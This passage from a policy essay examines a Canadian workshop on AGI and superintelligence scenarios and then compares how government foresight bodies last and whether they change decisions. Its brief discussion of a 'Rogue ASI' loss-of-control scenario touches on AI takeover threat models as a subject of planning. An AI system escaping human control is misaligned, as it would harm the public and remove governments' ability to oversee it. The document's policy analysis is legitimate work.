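Participants worried that nobody would notice a dangerous change in time. They wanted international monitoring of AI's abilities, with measurable thresholds and an agreed response to each. They also wanted companies to report incidents, with protection for whistleblowers, and proposed an "AI mission office" to bring people together. Several said it was the first time such a mix of experts had discussed these questions. By then, ChatGPT had been out for more than two years, and almost two years had passed since the Privy Council Office's own analysts wrote their warning.

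The group that discussed Rogue ASI expected events to move faster than officials could decide. Some members considered destroying electronics with electromagnetic pulses, but acknowledged that this would cause mass starvation. Preventing such a system looked much better than fighting it. They also suggested backups that do not depend on computers, which would help in a cyberattack or solar storm even if superintelligence never arrived.

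Canada's dependence on the United States caused the most awkward discussion. Those who considered a superintelligence under Chinese control saw no benefits, and some called it the worst thing that could happen. They found American control less threatening because the United States was an ally. Asked what would happen if American politics changed the alliance, some suggested hoping to be on its good side. At the time, President Trump was repeatedly saying that Canada should become the 51st state. The recommendations for a superintelligence under American control include sanctions on its owner, but Canada alone could hardly impose effective sanctions on its largest trading partner.

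One participant said the riskiest scenarios were those with superintelligence in the fewest hands. That is true of tyranny but less convincing for loss of control. In the Rogue ASI scenario, careful developers lose to reckless ones, and in Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman's model of an AI race, more competitors generally make a disaster more likely. A government that spread access widely to prevent a dictatorship could therefore increase the risk of an accident.

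#### From scenarios to policy

Cass-Beggs and da Mota divide possible policies into "no regrets" measures, which help in most scenarios, and "necessary bets", which matter mainly in one. Planners usually adopt the first kind and keep the second in reserve. Cass-Beggs and da Mota argue that AI may change too suddenly for that approach, and that governments may have to start both now. They add that even a 5% chance of AGI or superintelligence within five years would make it irresponsible to have no plan.

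At a 5% chance, a measure costing C$100 million would have to avert more than C$2 billion of damage to pay for itself on average. An emergency plan for isolating a data centre would probably be worth its cost. Stockpiles and citizen defence brigades, also among the bets, would cost more and might achieve little against a superintelligence. Cass-Beggs and da Mota consider the overall cost of acting now modest, but they do not estimate it.

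Some of the bets also conflict. The recommendation for AI Stall is to speed up adoption by removing regulatory obstacles, while the one for Precarious Precipice includes international limits on how much of society AI runs, if they prove necessary. A government can prepare for both, for instance by encouraging AI in tax offices while keeping it out of nuclear command, but it cannot both promote and restrict adoption everywhere. It would need some view of which scenario was approaching, which again depends on the monitoring that participants found missing.

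The summary came out in 2026, at least ten months after the workshop, and AI had advanced in the meantime. In Precarious Precipice, AI agents in 2030 complete software projects that would take an expert several hours or days. METR's measurements suggest that the best models had reached that level by November 2026, though the scenario's millions of humanoid robots were still far off. Anyone who repeats the exercise will need a more demanding middle scenario.

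#### No visible follow-up

The summary describes no government decision, budget or new office resulting from the workshop. It presents the conclusions as its authors' own, so the Privy Council Office's help in organising the workshop does not amount to an endorsement. Canada already had an AI Safety Institute, which the government launched in November 2024, four months before the workshop. Intelligence officials may have changed classified plans since the workshop without disclosing it publicly.

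In June 2026 the Canadian government published a national AI strategy. *Think Twice*, a critique by the Canadian Centre for Policy Alternatives, a left-leaning research group, argues that the strategy treats public scepticism mainly as something to overcome. It quotes the government's conclusion that Canadians "need to trust in its promise" if the country is to thrive. The group opposes much of the government's approach, but the passage it quotes fits the usual emphasis on adoption.

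Two months later, the Network for Strategic Analysis (2026), a Canadian security research network, was still answering the objection that countries that will not build AGI don't need to plan for it. It cited the workshop as a reason to prepare, and reported that more than thirty MPs and senators from different parties had called superintelligence a national security priority. Canada's Parliament has no Committee for the Future, but a House of Commons committee could follow part of the Finnish procedure by studying the workshop's recommendations and requesting a formal response. The government would have to respond within 120 days.

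## What makes government foresight last, and whether it changes decisions

Five common explanations for why some foresight bodies last are legal protection, closeness to power, cross-party support, usefulness to an organisation's current business, and a duty on leaders to respond. Finland's government has this duty to its parliament's Committee for the Future, but nobody in Ottawa had to respond to the AI workshop of March 2025.

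Two more cases help test them. New Zealand passed a law in 2020 that made government departments publish briefings on the long term. The US Coast Guard began writing scenarios in 1998, in a programme it now calls Project Evergreen.

| Body | Legal basis | Client | Independence | Time limit | Output cycle | Advanced AI | Survival | Documented effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Finland: Committee for the Future | Parliament's rules | Parliament | MPs from all sides | None | Four years | Little | Since 1993 | A climate target that became law |
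| Singapore: Centre for Strategic Futures | None of its own | Prime Minister's Office and ministries | Inside that office | None | National scenarios every few years | Little in public | Since 2009 | None that outsiders can confirm |
| Canada: Policy Horizons | None of its own | Federal government | Inside a department | None | Irregular | No AGI scenario | Since 1996 | None identified |
| US Coast Guard: Project Evergreen | Internal charter | The commandant | In-house | None | Four years | Not among its four latest subjects | Since 1998 | More long-term thinking; weak link to budgets |
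| New Zealand: long-term briefings | Act of Parliament | Ministers, Parliament and public | Officials write without ministers' approval | None | Three years | No first-round briefing on AGI | One briefing per cycle since 2026 | Minimal |
| Britain: AI scenarios | None of their own | Departments | Under the chief scientific adviser | None | 2023 and 2026 | Central | Two sets | Policy tests, but no known change of decision |
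| Britain: AI Security Institute | None of its own | Ministers | Part of the prime minister's new office | None | Continuous | Central | Since 2023 | Evidence for ministers' warnings |
| OECD: AI scenarios | International organisation | Member governments | Permanent staff | None | Irregular | Includes superintelligence | Continuing | Material for an international safety report |
| European Commission: foresight reports | Commission practice | Commission | In-house | None | Yearly, except 2024 | Small part | Since 2020 | None identified on advanced AI |
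| US: Office of Technology Assessment | Act of Congress | Congressional committees | Board split equally between parties | None | On request | AI research, in 1985 | Closed in 1995 | Savings that supporters put at $368 million |
| US: Strategic Futures Group | None of its own | President and public | Inside the intelligence agencies | None | Four years | Brief mentions | Closed in 2025 | Little direct effect on policy |
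| US: Office of Net Assessment | Pentagon directive | Defense secretary | Direct access to the secretary | None | Irregular | Secret | Closed in 2025; a smaller version may exist | Mostly secret |
| US: Pentagon AI Futures Steering Committee | Act of Congress | Pentagon and Congress | Members run the programmes concerned | End of 2027 | One report | Main subject | No public sign of a meeting | None yet |
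| US: Super Intelligence Force | Presidential decision | President | Inside the administration | 12 February 2027 | 120 days | Part of its work | Still at work | None yet |

The dedicated national foresight bodies with the longest records, in Finland, Singapore and Canada, have published little about AGI. The two American bodies that deal with AGI most directly will both expire by the end of 2027.

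### Testing the explanations

Finland's experience is consistent with the idea that legal protection helps foresight last, because its committee is written into parliament's own rules. But legal protection did not save the Office of Technology Assessment, which Congress stopped funding without repealing its founding act. A law can still slow a government down. New Zealand's government needed ten months to get its changes through Parliament, which gave opponents time to object in public.

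Singapore's centre has done well close to power, but Margaret Thatcher closed Britain's Central Policy Review Staff, which was just as close, after a leak embarrassed her. In *Strategic Foresight in U.S. Agencies*, Scoblic (2021) concludes that an office's influence depends more on the president's support than on the office's institutional form. He proposes a foresight board that reports to the president's executive office, with political appointees in charge and officials on loan from other agencies. But if he is right about presidential support, the next president could ignore the board.

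Finland also fits the idea that support across parties helps foresight last, since government and opposition MPs share the committee's work. The Office of Technology Assessment is an exception, since it was closed even though its board was split evenly between the parties.

The Coast Guard is the best example of foresight that helps with an agency's current work. Scoblic found that its scenario exercises affected both what it did in the present and how it thought about the future. The Office of Technology Assessment is again the exception, since its supporters claimed that it saved money, but this did not protect it from closure.

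A duty to respond exists in Finland, where the committee has lasted through eleven prime ministers. Canada's Policy Horizons has lasted 30 years without such a duty, so a foresight body does not need one to survive.

Another possible explanation is that each new leader of the Coast Guard gets a personal stake in Project Evergreen. Defense Media Network's *Project Evergreen* describes a four-year cycle built around the commandant's term, in which each new commandant can choose the next set of planning scenarios. A new president had no such choice with *Global Trends*, which analysts had mostly written already. However, a commandant who chooses the scenarios can leave out the uncomfortable ones.

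Practitioners elsewhere also worry about leadership changes. Greenblott and colleagues interviewed two outside experts and people who worked on foresight in 19 federal agencies for *Strategic Foresight in the Federal Government*. First Branch Forecast's *Foresight in the Federal Government* (2020) cites that survey in reporting that turnover among senior leaders can weaken support for foresight. The CIA relied on long-serving staff who knew its senior leaders well, but those relationships help only while the leaders stay.

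#### Too few cases, and the wrong ones

Fourteen cases are too few to settle which explanation is right. Five yes-or-no traits can combine in 32 ways, so most combinations have no example. Traits also occur together. Finland's committee has legal protection, support across parties and a government that must respond, and nobody can tell from one country which of these has made it last.

Well-known units are also easier to find than failed ones. A small team that wrote two reports and lost its funding may leave no trace online. Ross Dawson takes the growth of his directory to 79 bodies as a sign that government foresight is growing, but the list would also have grown if he had searched harder.

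Overlooking units that closed quietly can distort comparisons as well as make foresight look more durable than it is. Suppose 20 units have a founding law and 20 do not, and half of each group closes. A researcher finds all the survivors and all ten closed units that had a law, because closing them took debates and votes, but only two of the ten without a law, which closed quietly. The survival rate then appears to be 50% with a law and 83% without one, so legal protection looks harmful even though it made no difference.

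### Survival is not influence

A foresight body can last because it matters, or because it is too cheap and harmless for anyone to bother closing. Policy Horizons has survived with no identified effect on a law or budget. The Office of Net Assessment challenged official estimates of Soviet military spending that later proved too low, but a defense secretary still abolished it. Scoblic considers *Global Trends* a rare example of real foresight in American foreign policy but finds that it had little direct impact on policy. Closing it therefore deprived the government of a source of ideas but may have affected few decisions.

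Influence can even shorten a foresight unit's life. If a report stops a minister's favourite project, the minister may turn against the unit and cut its budget. Units whose reports nobody reads avoid this risk, so judging units only by how long they have lasted would favour those with little influence.

### What the evaluations found

The School of International Futures studied foresight in eight countries for the British government in 2021: Canada, Finland, Malaysia, the Netherlands, New Zealand, Singapore, the United Arab Emirates and the United States. Its researchers reviewed published work, held semi-structured interviews and ran a workshop with leading practitioners. They found "no silver bullet" and advised governments to treat foresight as an ecosystem of interdependent parts.

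That finding is plausible, but the study looked at countries that used foresight comprehensively and included no group of countries where it had failed. Even if all eight had trained their officials well, the countries where foresight failed might have done so too. The school also drew on its own experience of helping more than 50 organisations with foresight, so it had a professional interest in the subject. A harsher test came within about five years of the study, when the United States closed two of its best-known foresight offices and New Zealand cut its briefings.

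Scoblic studied one programme in much more depth: the Coast Guard's scenario exercises, which had been running for 23 years when he wrote. He wanted to know how the programme took root, lasted and influenced strategy. He found that the exercises gave leaders a structure for thinking about the future, and that leaders then thought about it more. The cost was modest and even sceptics in the service saw some value in the work, though Scoblic acknowledges that the return on such exercises is often hard to measure.

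In his explanation, officials focus on the short term partly because the long term is so uncertain that they do not know what to do with it, and scenarios give them something definite to discuss. This explanation does not depend on elections, so if it is right, longer terms of office would not be enough to make governments plan ahead. Officials would still need methods such as scenarios.

The U.S. Coast Guard credits its Evergreen programme with making "maritime domain awareness" (knowing what is happening at sea) central to its strategy. It also links the programme to its later interest in polar missions. But melting Arctic ice would have drawn the service's attention anyway, and the Coast Guard has reason to speak well of its own programme.

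A 2020 assessment by a RAND centre was less favourable. According to CNAS (2022), it found that the Coast Guard's strategy and planning generally lacked obvious connections to any systematic foresight. Both findings may be true. An officer who has spent three days imagining the 2040s may make better decisions for years afterwards without citing the exercise in a budget request. However, this influence ends when the officer retires, and nobody can check it in the meantime.

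The Coast Guard is also an unusually good case. Government Executive's *Federal Foresight Community of Interest Turns Five* (2019) lists its foresight capability as probably one of the two strongest outside the Defense Department. It is still active. In 2024, according to the U.S. Coast Guard, more than 120 experts took part in its workshops, which led to reports on space, Antarctica, the seabed and hostile acts short of war. Scoblic did not compare the Coast Guard with a similar service that didn't use scenarios, because he had none, so his study cannot show how the Coast Guard would have acted without them.

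#### Evidence with a comparison group

Some studies compare people or organisations, but not whole government foresight units. In field experiments published in 2015, Shardul Phadnis and colleagues asked transport planners to judge long-range investments before and after working with scenarios. The planners changed their judgements according to how an investment fared in the scenario they saw, and tended to favour more flexible options afterwards. The experiments could not show whether the new judgements were better, because nobody yet knew how the investments would turn out.

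René Rohrbeck and Menes Etingue Kum compared companies' foresight practices in 2008 with their results in 2015. Companies whose practices suited their circumstances were about a third more profitable than average. But good managers might produce both good foresight and good profits, and governments have no profits to compare.

Forecasting has the best evidence, because researchers can assign people at random and score their answers. In a tournament that a US intelligence research agency sponsored from 2011 to 2015, some volunteers got less than an hour of training in probability and others got none. The trained group's Brier scores were 6–11% better in each of the four years. Most of the questions concerned events within about a year, so the result is weak evidence about forecasts for 2040, but it does show that an evaluation with a proper comparison is possible.

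A government could run a randomized trial of scenario workshops. If 40 teams were about to write spending plans, officials could choose 20 at random to attend a workshop, then ask reviewers who did not know which teams had attended to judge all 40 plans against the same set of shocks. Teams would talk to each other, which would make the workshops' effect harder to detect, but the trial would cost little more than the workshops.

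### Why a prevented disaster is hard to credit

Even an effective plan produces little evidence that it works when the danger is rare. Suppose a country has a 10% chance per decade of a serious AI accident, and a new emergency plan may have cut that to 5%. An auditor thinks it equally likely that the plan works or does nothing. A decade without an accident has a 95% chance if the plan works and a 90% chance if it doesn't, so after one such decade the auditor's confidence in the plan should rise from 50% to only about 51%. It would take about 430 years without an accident to reach odds of ten to one in the plan's favour.

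An office can also look wasteful because nobody uses its plans, even if it chose their subjects perfectly. If it writes five emergency plans and each has an independent 10% chance of being needed in the next decade, there is a 59% chance that the government will need none of them.

Evaluators can learn more about whether foresight works by measuring things that happen often than by waiting for disasters. They can measure, for example, how quickly officials reach the right person in an exercise, or how many spending plans change after a stress test. A department could also write down its intended decision before a foresight project starts and compare it with the one it makes afterwards. These measures are imperfect, since a changed decision may be a worse one, but they would provide some evidence within a year.

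### New Zealand's test of a legal duty

New Zealand's Public Service Act 2020 required the heads of government departments to publish a long-term insights briefing at least once every three years. They chose the subjects themselves and did not need ministers' approval. They had to consult the public twice, first on the subject and then on a draft. A briefing could describe the strengths and weaknesses of policy options but not recommend one. A parliamentary committee would then examine it.

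The law left out two things. Ministers did not have to reply, and departments received no extra money.

Menzies, Jackson and Boston (2024) reviewed all 19 briefings from the first round. All three had advised on the system's design or on individual briefings, so they had no obvious reason to want it to fail. They concluded that the briefings had made minimal impact on public debate or policy, but thought it was too early to judge the long-term effect.

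The 19 briefings were due by June 2022, in time to influence party manifestos for the October 2023 election, but nine didn't arrive until 2023, partly because of the pandemic. Fourteen used at least one foresight technique, but only four developed specific scenarios. About half dealt with a critical long-term issue, by the reviewers' criteria. Most avoided politically sensitive subjects, although the Treasury raised the possibility of a capital gains tax. None was mainly about advanced AI, and the closest was a transport briefing on self-driving vehicles.

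Parliament did little with them. Most committee reviews were perfunctory, no committee appears to have sought independent advice, and the full Parliament did not debate the committees' reports before the election. Some officials found the work worthwhile, and the tax department told MPs it had enjoyed the chance to look beyond immediate concerns. But many others found the workload too heavy and seemed unlikely to volunteer again.

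A new government decided to cut the system back. The Department of the Prime Minister and Cabinet had reviewed the first round in 2023, but it examined only how departments had produced the briefings, not their quality or possible influence. The Public Service Commission's *Regulatory Impact Statement* (2025) records that the proposed cut was exempt from impact analysis because changes to internal administration would have little wider effect. Agencies gave mixed feedback. Neither the review nor the statement covered whether the briefings had improved any decision.

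The main arguments for the cut were cost and overlap. In *Public Service Amendment Bill* (2025), the Governance and Administration Committee accepted that some briefings had duplicated others or provided limited value, but it also considered it important for officials to share their long-term thinking with the public. Its majority supported a single briefing and removed the consultation on its subject. The Labour and Green parties disagreed. Labour counted a reduction from 34 briefings to one, though there were 19 in the first round, when several departments worked together.

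David Wilson, the Clerk of the House, objected on more practical grounds. Almost every parliamentary committee had been receiving a briefing in its own field, and he argued that replacing these with a single document would weaken committees' ability to question departments about the long term. He suggested that departments keep writing briefings while the prime minister's department coordinated them, as RNZ's *MPs hear submissions on Public Service Bill* (2025) reports. Menzies and colleagues had also wanted fewer, better-coordinated briefings, so even supporters of the system agreed with the government about part of the problem.

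Departments were still publishing second-round briefings while Parliament debated the change. The Public Service Commission's *Published briefings* (2026) lists two on new technology from February 2026, one about defence after 2035 and the other about prisons in 2050.

The New Zealand Parliament's *Public Service Amendment Act 2026* came into force on 3 June. The head of the prime minister's department must now produce one briefing in each three-year period. The first period began on 1 June 2026, so the first briefing could arrive as late as May 2029. The department head must still write each briefing independently of ministers and consult the public on a draft. The department must also issue guidance on long-term thinking, and heads of departments are responsible for advising ministers on the long-term implications of policies.

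The legal duty therefore produced documents, and part of it survived a change of government, but it did not make ministers or MPs pay attention. The single briefing may get more attention because it comes from the centre of government, but it will also have to cover earthquakes, ageing and other subjects, which will limit the space for AI.

### Remedies and what they cost

#### When leaders ignore the work

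Requiring ministers to respond to the briefings is the obvious remedy for New Zealand's problem, but it could also make the briefings more timid. Menzies and colleagues explain that omitting this requirement reduced the risk of conflict between officials and their ministers, yet the briefings were still cautious. Officials who know their minister must respond publicly to everything in a briefing may leave out the most awkward parts.

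A government's reply can also lack substance. In April 2025 the British government answered a report on strategic thinking from the Liaison Committee, which consists mainly of MPs who chair other committees. According to WiredGov's *Government Response welcomed by former and current Liaison Committee chairs*, the prime minister pointed to new "mission boards" and confirmed a new working definition of government strategy. Bernard Jenkin, who had led the inquiry, welcomed the response as a sign that committees can have influence. A shared definition may help departments work together, but it does not require them to prepare for anything.

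A stricter duty would cover only a few warnings, perhaps five a year. For each, the minister would either name an official, an action and a date, or explain why the government would do nothing. This would take up ministers' time and give opponents a list of refusals to quote after a disaster. Giving opponents that list is also the duty's purpose, since it would create some of the blame for neglect that voters rarely assign.

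#### When money or political support disappears

Multi-year funding protects a unit from sudden cuts and from having to please the agencies that top up its budget, as Policy Horizons has had to do. A grant that ran two years past the next election would let a new government see some of the unit's work before deciding its future. But it would also protect bad units. If a unit that received £4 million a year proved useless after the first year of a five-year grant, the government could waste another £16 million. An outside review halfway through would reduce that risk. Even a multi-year grant isn't completely safe, because a legislature can usually take back money it has promised.

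Basing foresight in parliament protects it from ministers, and British campaigners want the UK to do this. *Why long term national strategy is mission critical for British democracy*, published by the School of International Futures in March 2026, argued that Parliament could create its own Committee for the Future within the year.

British committees have more influence than their lack of formal power suggests. Researchers at University College London studied seven of them from 1997 to 2010 and conducted more than 50 interviews. The Nuffield Foundation (2011), which funded the study, reports that governments implemented about a third of the recommendations that called for significant policy change. The committees may have had more effect by "generating fear" than through their recommendations, because officials considered how they would defend a decision if questioned.

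A parliamentary hearing about advanced AI may worry ministers more than one about 2050, from which they have little to fear. But MPs have little time, cannot normally see secret test results, and do not control departments' budgets. A parliament can also close its own foresight body, as the US Congress did.

#### When nobody turns a warning into action

Governments could agree in advance to take certain actions when certain signs appear. The UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* brings together two years of tests on advanced models, and governments could use measurements like these to set the thresholds for acting. For example, the government might isolate some hospital networks once AI systems could break into a standard test network without help.

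Warnings of rare dangers are often false alarms. Suppose a dangerous change occurs in 5% of years, and a sign appears in 90% of those years but also in 10% of the safe ones. When the sign appears, the danger is real with probability 0.045 / (0.045 + 0.095), or about 32%. If acting in time would save £500 million, the government should be willing to spend up to about £160 million on each alarm. That would justify a £20 million precaution but not a £300 million shutdown. The first response should therefore be cheap and easy to reverse, with more expensive steps only after further checks.

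A trigger can also measure the wrong thing. In June 2009 the World Health Organization declared a swine flu pandemic, using criteria based on the virus's spread, not its severity. Several governments had vaccine contracts that depended on such a declaration. The outbreak proved milder than many had feared, and France cancelled 50 million of the 94 million doses it had ordered. An AI threshold based only on task length could fail in the same way if systems became able to do month-long projects that posed little danger. Someone would need the authority to revise the threshold, but that person could also weaken it under pressure from companies.

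#### When nobody can tell good foresight from bad

Scored forecasts would give foresight units a record that outsiders could check. *Global Trends* rarely offered one, so both its admirers and its critics could pick examples that supported their view. A small forecasting panel costs little to run, but officials may resist a public record of their mistakes, and forecasting next year's events well does not prove skill at predicting the next decade.

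Forecasts that change policy are harder to score. Suppose one analyst gives a 60% chance of a major AI-enabled attack and another gives 10%. The government believes the higher figure, repairs its networks and prevents the attack. The first analyst then scores 0.36 and the second 0.01 (lower is better), even though the first analyst's warning prompted the repairs. Analysts could instead forecast what will happen if the government does nothing, but nobody can score that forecast once the government has acted. Scores are therefore most useful for outcomes that policy cannot easily change, such as how capable foreign AI models become.

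#### When nobody has the job of watching AI

In April 2026 the Centre for Emerging Technology and Security, part of Britain's Alan Turing Institute, proposed a standing AI assessment function for national security, with staff from several disciplines. *UK urged to broaden AI strategy beyond scaling race* (Horton, 2026) reports that the centre identified 15 emerging approaches that could shape the next generation of AI, including new model designs, training methods and hardware. The centre expects progress to come mostly from combining them, and thinks automated AI research could let developers explore many more at once.

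The proposal addresses a real gap. The AI Security Institute mainly tests models that companies have already built, and a scenario team may revise its assumptions only every few years. A standing group could notice when a new training method had made both the tests and the assumptions out of date. It could also preserve knowledge of past warnings, which a 120-day task force loses when it closes.

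The obvious objection to a separate foresight group is that it would duplicate existing work. The institute already studies trends, the Government Office for Science writes scenarios, and intelligence analysts assess foreign programmes. A group of 30 specialists at £150,000 each would cost £4.5 million a year before computing and secure offices, and it would probably recruit some of them from those teams. Attaching the function to the institute would be cheaper, but if the institute's tests missed something, the testers' own colleagues would have to say so.

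Its focus on national security would also leave gaps. Analysts with that remit would look for cyber weapons and Chinese breakthroughs before they looked for a collapse in junior office jobs. The labour and health departments would need a way to question the group and get answers they could use without security clearance. The centre also recommends faster adoption of AI, so ministers would have to decide whether the same people should assess AI's dangers and promote its use.
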